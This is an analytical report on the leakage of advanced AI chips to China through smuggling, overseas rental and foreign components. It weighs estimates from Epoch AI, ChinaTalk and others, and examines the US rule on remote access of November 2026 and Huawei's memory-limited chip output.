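Calculating a leakage rate also requires the quantity withheld. ChinaTalk estimates China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100e and cites a world total of 20 million. If Chinese firms would have bought a tenth of the world's AI chips without the controls, the controls withheld about 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 diverted gives a leakage rate of 0.43 from diversion alone. If they would have bought a quarter, the rate is 0.15. Both shares are assumptions, and across them and Epoch AI's full interval, the rate ranges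 from 0.06 to about 1.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their rated speed suggests. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers get no official support or software updates. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well they work in large clusters, where faults are common, or how easily other engineers could repair them.

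### Mirror statistics

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared export and import records for servers, a method called mirror statistics that China's State Council also used for smuggled rare earths. It found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

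Smuggling could well produce such a gap, because someone who diverts servers has good reason to mislabel them when they leave Malaysia but less reason to do so in China, where selling them is legal. The missing $3.2 billion would amount to 180,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases (roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e), or about 30 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The number would be lower if Chinese importers declared the higher prices that smuggled chips fetch.

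But there are innocent explanations for gaps like this:

- China records imports by the country that made the goods. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Singapore dealer who then sells it to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor could turn out up to 5,000 racks a month.
- Goods that pass through a free trade zone without formally entering Malaysia may never appear in its export statistics, whether or not the trade is lawful.
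- Customs officers in the two countries may classify the same machine differently, or record it in different years.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. This normally adds a few per cent, far too little to explain a sixfold difference.

Some of the $3.8 billion may also be ordinary, unrestricted servers. The gap is good evidence that something is wrong with the records, and smuggling is a plausible cause, but a mirror comparison cannot show which chips the servers contained.

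Other suspicious figures also have plausible ordinary explanations. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, over four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers were hurrying to get hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, and Malaysia was building data centres quickly. Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, up from 8.5 per cent the year before. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*, Nvidia says it assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer. Few of the chips go to Singapore.

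Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. It places 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

The 10 per cent figure is consistent with the median smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's totals for legal purchases and domestic production come to about 7 per cent of the world's computing power, and 660,000 smuggled H100e would add 3 per cent. With 1.6 million smuggled H100e, China's share would be about 15 per cent, so the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence against the top of Epoch AI's interval. However, the figures cover different periods, and customs data would miss any chips that smugglers declared as other goods on arrival in China.

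### Individual shipments in trade records

Shipment records can identify particular chips, but they cover far less of the trade. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it believes traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts.

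These sums are far smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, as expected, because C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it and searched only six months of Chinese government records. The findings show that diversion occurs, but they cannot be used to estimate its scale.

Even when a customs record names the chip, the shipment may be legitimate. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, for instance, so a shipment there from Taiwan need not be suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of the chips on a single day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments. Some of the valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, which is more suspicious than the route. The article also says that the US government provides most of C4ADS's funding.

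### Charges in the United States

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed most of them on to China through brokers, and that the conspirators used replica servers to mislead inspectors.

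The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025, the only period for which it gives a specific figure. Some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two amounts. If only the $510 million reached China, the case would account for about 29,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

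The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Supermicro put the two employees on leave, ended its relationship with the contractor and said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

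Prosecutors announced another case in October 2026, against the owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer. They allege that he conspired to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them. He too has not yet been tried. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes one of the alleged shipments, in which 27 servers worth $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China.

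The Earthmade case is a small test of the detection rate. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but Epoch AI's April 2026 list does not name Earthmade. At $25,000 per H100, $300 million would buy about 12,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the listed total. A few more cases of this size would hardly change the estimate.

The Information reported that a network of companies, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Outlook India says Reuters could not verify the report. If it is true, this one network smuggled almost as much computing power as all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list combined, and the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is too low. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and several related companies on a trade blacklist over the risk of diversion, which was an administrative decision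 rather than a court finding.

### Prosecutions in Singapore and seizures in Malaysia

Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025. According to Gao and Hawkins in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*, the men allegedly misled Dell and Supermicro about who would use servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) put the transactions at about $390 million. Malaysian authorities said at the time that they had found no evidence of fraud involving Nvidia chips shipped from Singapore. Singapore has now charged a total of four people and four companies in such cases.

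To convict, the Singapore courts must find that the defendants lied to a supplier. A conviction would not necessarily show that the servers reached China, so it would not be enough on its own to count their chips as leakage.

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The owners had declared them as computer components. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) gives their value as 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. On 15 October, officers seized 30 more servers there, worth about $12.2 million. The Associated Press (2026) reports that customs officials attribute both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

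Malaysian officials have said only that the October shipment came from one Asian country and was going to another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, they have not named the chips, the destination or the buyer. China is the obvious guess for the destination.

If the whole gap in the server statistics was smuggling, about $1.6 billion of servers a year went from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. The $25 million that customs officers seized in 2026 would be less than 2 per cent of that annual amount. Seizures alone suggest that the risk of being caught at the Malaysian border is much lower than the 10 per cent in the earlier price-gap example, although prosecutors can still bring charges years later.

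### The server rack in Shanghai

The best-documented single machine is a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips built by the Taiwanese server company Gigabyte. In November 2026 Bloomberg matched serial numbers in Chinese documents to the rack and reported that it had been installed in a Shanghai data centre. A local firm had pledged it as security for a bank loan, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*.

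Three days after the report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and that it did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, and said it would stop supplying the Malaysian customer if that company had broken the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte also said it had obtained all the necessary export permits and that the rack was a sample unit.

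Gigabyte traced the rack from Taiwan to Malaysia, confirming the first part of the route. The evidence for the rest comes from the Chinese documents, and nobody has established who moved the rack or whether the Malaysian buyer knew. The data centre has links to a former Megaspeed executive, who the company says left in August 2025. The unnamed Malaysian customer is not among the companies that Washington blacklisted.

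The case also points to loan records, a source of evidence that earlier estimates did not use. A company that borrows against a server has to describe it to the lender, even though smugglers may have hidden it from customs. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of loans to linked companies, much of it listed at the same data centre. The records do not show that all of this equipment contained restricted chips.

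### Malaysia's and Singapore's own rules

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to watch shipments of Nvidia chips closely and make sure they stayed in the data centres that had ordered them. Later that year Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to the Associated Press. Customs officers could then stop a shipment under Malaysian law. They seized the servers at the airport partly because the shippers had no permit.

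It is therefore odd that The Rakyat Post describes Malaysia as admitting, in November 2026, that it had no specific law against physically re-exporting chips. Perhaps this means that Malaysia relies on a permit requirement rather than a law written for chip diversion. The government also asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers so that officials could check where the chips went. Officials had apparently been trying to police these chips without a full list of their owners. By then the US government had tightened its licensing rules for the region, and Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours.

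Singapore has relied more on prosecution. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it does not enforce unilateral US export controls but will prosecute fraud and other breaches of Singapore law, Outlook India reports. That statement and the fraud charges fit a narrower approach than the one described by Tom's Hardware, which writes that Singapore has adopted controls similar to Malaysia's. Under the narrower approach, a buyer who lies to Dell about the end user commits a crime in Singapore, but buying truthfully from a willing supplier may be legal.

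Tighter rules in one country can push the trade into another. C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam and India, which suggests that traders already have other routes. India's export controls cover some advanced chips, but its government has not confirmed any smuggling case like those in Malaysia and Singapore.

### What smuggled chips cost in China

Smuggled chips cost substantially more in China than their manufacturers charge. Epoch AI suggests that they may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and three large deals fall in or near that range:

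| Seller | Chips | Manufacturer's price | Sale price in China | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% |
| "William" | 2,400 | about $60 million | $120 million | about 100% |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about $50 million | $103 million | about 106% |

The manufacturer's price for William's chips is an estimate based on $25,000 per H100, the price implied by other cases on Epoch AI's list. Some of the premium may be for equipment or services included in the sale prices but not in the manufacturer's prices.

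The risk of seizure cannot easily explain premiums this high. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of being caught required a premium of 41 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance would require only 16 per cent. If buyers pay 50 to 100 per cent more, the rest must cover other costs, such as financing and several layers of middlemen, or go as profit to the few dealers who can get large orders through. If it is profit, more competition among smugglers would lower the price and increase the number of chips reaching China, even if enforcement stayed the same.

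Rental prices in China did not suggest a severe shortage. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. Chinese buyers still had many Nvidia chips that they had imported legally before the controls tightened, which may have kept rents down even while buyers paid high prices for new servers.

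## Renting restricted chips in third countries

A company can use a chip without possessing it, whereas goods such as coffee or tin have to reach the buyer before they can be used. A Chinese developer can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and copy the finished model back to China as a file, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

The stamps and certificates used to enforce the coffee quotas would be useless for chip rentals, since they only work on goods in transit. The data centre's operator and its customer are best placed to see the trade, and both benefit from it.

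Rental also needs a different measure from smuggling, because firms can use a rented chip only until the lease ends but a smuggled one for its whole working life. Renting 100,000 chips for a year gives Chinese firms 100,000 chip-years of computing, while smuggling in 100,000 chips that last five years gives them 500,000. Estimates of rented capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) apply to a single date. Adding them to the stock of smuggled chips shows what Chinese firms can use on that date, but not what they will have once the leases run out.

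### Leases abroad and the law before November 2026

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to build an AI model there and take it home.

Larger companies routinely rent chips abroad. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies train some of their newest models in Singapore and Malaysia. The newspaper's sources described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20. If they are right, restricting purchases pushed some demand into rentals. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

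The trade extends beyond Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Some Chinese firms have also put money into the operators. According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, Reuters found filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

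These rentals were possible because BIS said in 2009 that US export rules do not cover providing computing capacity, a view it reaffirmed in 2014 (Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). The operator sends its customer no hardware, software or technology, so BIS did not consider the rental an export.

A supplier needed a licence to ship the same chips to a data centre in Malaysia if a Chinese company owned the data centre. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from other operators in the region.

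BIS set some limits on renting. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a foreign data centre might require a licence if the data centre trained models for Chinese parties and the supplier knew of a high probability of military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). Nvidia reportedly asked its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The limit looks like an attempt to keep those customers just under half of a data centre's computing power, because BIS says a licence was already required above half.

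### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Cloud providers do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. It starts with the roughly 16 million H100e at the main US cloud providers, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates how much of the remainder Chinese firms could be using. The upper figure is therefore the most they could be renting, and is probably far above the real amount.

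ChinaTalk has a narrower estimate, based on a model of China's total supply. As of November 2026, it estimates that about a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese firms is rented abroad. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a larger share, about a third (roughly 1.2 million H100e), of the computing power in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share of the total at more than a third. The lower figure comes from a new model, so it isn't evidence that Chinese firms now rent less.

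The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar forecast for 2026, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary, cites through the South China Morning Post. The institute estimated that Chinese firms had 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it rented abroad. It expected them to have 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented abroad. The institute also called for Washington to tighten access to foreign clouds, so its forecast describes a future without the November rule.

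Before the rule, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis predicted slower growth, with overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies doubling by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts. The different units explain part of the gap, because newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity, but a near-tripling in about a year is still hard to reconcile with a doubling in about three.

Data on individual sites are more concrete. By ChinaTalk's count, the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Data centres are easier to find than leases, but researchers have to infer who the tenants are. DayOne,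 which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company it describes only as a global technology firm with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance.

If it is, ByteDance may be using some of those chips to choose videos for TikTok users in Europe or America. That use is not leakage, because ByteDance would want those chips abroad even without the controls.

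With these reservations, rental had probably overtaken smuggling by late 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, though smugglers will have added to that since. The earlier calculation of the leakage rate from diversion assumed that Chinese firms would otherwise have bought a tenth to a quarter of the world's AI chips. On the same assumptions, 1 million rented H100e would add 0.22 to 0.65 to the rate. Comparing rentals in late 2026 with an older, smaller total for world chip sales inflates both figures.

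ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs in six leading models that their four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. No Chinese company can buy those chips legally, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them, though the analysis cannot show which.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November, when BIS published it in the Federal Register (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). Comments are due by 18 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the text.

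Under the main provision, a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

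The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 222 of Nvidia's B300s, so three racks of 72 B300s fall just under it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order, without a licence.

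BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold:

- **Splitting a lease between sites.** The computing power at "linked data centres" counts together if the sites share workloads, even when their only link is digital. A customer could still rent 400 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but could not use them for one training run.
- **Renting through someone else.** Access through an intermediary counts. A&O Shearman notes that this includes a customer with no Chinese ownership that trains or supplies models for a user in China.
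- **Changing tenants after delivery.** If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence.
- **Not asking.** If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary.

Operators that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports. That threat matters much more to operators who want Nvidia's next generation of chips than to those content with what they have. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting when the period ends.

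A separate provision, aimed mainly at smuggling, requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the product, quantity and parties to each sale, according to the National Law Review.

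The exemption does not apply to the control on renting. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Tencent.

Two gaps remain. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could apparently still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Operators also need no licence if they provide the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, but the same chips can run both kinds of system, so someone would have to check how they were being used. Most of DayOne's revenue comes from a short-video company, so the breadth of this exception could decide how much of the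 capacity in Johor the rule affects.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS can impose every part of it under the existing statute. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law.

### First effects

Some effects preceded the rule. In early November, Oracle pulled out of a deal that would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years. US officials had expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Reuters found that other Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted, and that traders in China were stockpiling smuggled Nvidia chips. Its sources attributed the stockpiling to fear of a crackdown on smuggling, though it is also what one would expect if buyers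 turn to smuggling when rental becomes harder.

In late November Nvidia told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. A complete halt would go further than the rule, which requires licences but does not forbid shipments. Confusion may have been one reason for the halt. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90-day period was running. BIS issued guidance on 1 December, almost two weeks into that period.

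Lenders also reacted. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million of credit.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply and that his government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had clarified the requirements (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). But his ministry did not have details of the operators' Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst who found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality. Some operators provide only the building and power to companies that bring their own servers,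 and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. BIS's presumption will be hard on these operators because it applies to those who cannot answer as well as those who refuse.

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many controlled chips they import, but the government does not expect to bring its data centre bill to parliament until 2027. Thailand promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. Singapore wants to negotiate trusted access for its companies, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

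The economic damage may be small even in Malaysia, which CIMB Bank considers the most exposed country in Southeast Asia. In the bank's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction would reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to stay strong but shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. Destination bans usually have this result. Malaysia would keep most of its industry, though Malaysian and Singaporean cloud companies could lose business to American competitors that can import chips without a licence.

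There is little evidence so far of harm to Chinese developers. Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, due in November, was behind schedule. One source thought the new restrictions could push it into 2027. The delay was already apparent a week after the rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain much of it. American companies had also been stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, and analysts expected this to have a faster effect than the rule. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, but only if it lost all its computing power abroad.

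In ChinaTalk's model of the longer-term effect, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops puts China's supply for advanced training a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore depends on the rule stopping roughly half of that computing power. No data yet exist to test that assumption. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published its criteria, and the deadline for existing operators has not yet passed. The estimate is also for computing power, and the delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter.

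### The argument over rented and owned chips

Supporters of allowing rental argue that it gives Washington more control than a sale would. A chip in Shanghai is beyond American reach, but an operator in Johor can close a customer's account and needs Nvidia's goodwill to expand. Oracle's cancelled lease supports this argument, because 100,000 chips became unavailable to Tencent without anyone having to find or seize them. Monitoring is also possible in principle, since the operator knows who pays and how much computing power they use.

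In practice, nobody with an interest in monitoring was doing it. Before November 2026, providers had no general duty to report their Chinese customers to Washington, and Malaysia's government had no list of them. An estimate with an upper bound 13 times its lower bound is not a sign of effective oversight. The new rule makes monitoring more likely, but it does so by threatening the business that the argument was meant to protect.

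Cutting off a customer also affects only future computing. Once a Chinese company has trained a model in Malaysia, it can keep a copy in China and use it after the lease ends, although losing the rented chips would make it harder to run the model for large numbers of users. The long contracts common in Southeast Asia make a cut-off more expensive for operators and their lenders, who are likely to resist it.

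Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long maintained that selling to Chinese companies keeps them reliant on American technology. Renting has the same effect without handing over the hardware, because Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei loses customers it would need to improve its own.

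Rental creates this dependence by supplying the capability that the controls were meant to deny. Chinese developers can rent newer chips than they can legally import, in clusters large enough for their most ambitious training. A government that accepts this has to believe that the ability to withdraw access later is worth more than the models trained in the meantime. That ability is worth less the sooner Chinese companies could replace the rented chips. Analysts quoted by Feng think that Huawei's systems may fill part of the gap by 2027.

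## Production outside the controls: Chinese chips and foreign toolmakers

Huawei's ability to replace Nvidia chips depends on how many chips it can make, which is limited mainly by memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it would be 6 per cent.

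### Huawei's chips by type of memory

Epoch AI built its estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the Samsung stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
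| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is a rough split of the 880,000 total. Each Ascend 950 of either version counts as half an H100e, which leaves about 0.8 H100e for each 910C. On these figures, chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units but 43 per cent of the computing power.

Half of the chips have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so Huawei designed it for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, when memory speed matters less. The rating of half an H100e is generous for most other work.

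The estimate matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. The match gives the estimate only limited support, because the 750,000 in the first row also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, assumed the unusual growth in their revenue came from smuggling, and converted it to memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

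### Foreign parts in the chips of 2025

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and could have made almost none of them without foreign parts. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their start, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

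Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 of its older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. If a fifth of chips fail during packaging, this production needed about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make another 280,000 910Cs. Using smuggled HBM in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more, which brings the total to the 430,000 in the table. The calculation includes Chinese-made HBM only from 2026.

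Many of the logic dies were foreign too. In 2024 Huawei got around US controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that this stockpile, or "die bank", sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025, and that output would have been much lower without it.

The TSMC dies and the smuggled HBM were diverted components, so the computing power they provided was leakage even though the finished chips were Huawei's. The HBM that Samsung sold before the controls began was stockpiled legally and was not leakage, but it postponed Huawei's memory shortage by about two years.

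Rival estimates for 2025 differ partly because of these foreign parts. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that argues for tighter controls, cites a US government assessment that Huawei was "indigenously manufacturing" no more than 200,000 Ascends that year. If that figure covers only chips with dies made in China, it could be consistent with a total of 800,000. But the committee also cites press reports of the equivalent of 250,000 910Cs, so the estimates probably also differ on the total.

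### Memory supply to 2028

Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese and smuggled HBM, or do without. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* ranks CXMT as China's leading maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory), and the company is expanding fast. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 to 65 per cent, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also want it.

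If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That is hardly more than it will make in 2026 with memory from all sources. Two years of rapid growth at CXMT would do little more than replace the foreign HBM and the slower memory.

Foreign memory could raise the total. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to it, and its output reaches about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. In the 2026 estimate, smuggled HBM supports a third as many 950DTs as Chinese HBM does. If that ratio held in 2028, output would be about 1.3 million H100e.

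The projection for Chinese HBM leaves out chips like the 950PR, which outnumber chips with Chinese HBM by three to one in 2026. The 1 per cent figure will therefore be too low if Huawei keeps making them, but its published plans to 2029 suggest that it does not intend to continue.

More memory will also help Huawei less over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and it pairs 2.7 times as much computing power with each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also finds that Huawei is falling behind, with output at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent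 in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

### SMIC and Chinese lithography

Fabrication limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for at least 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines. It estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those to get millions of Ascend dies. But SMIC fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does on the process that will make Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

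SMIC also wastes more silicon. A defect ruins the die it lands on, so large dies fail more often than small ones. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming a 70 per cent yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, about 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 950's smaller dies. This is probably why Huawei shrank the dies when it moved production from TSMC to SMIC.

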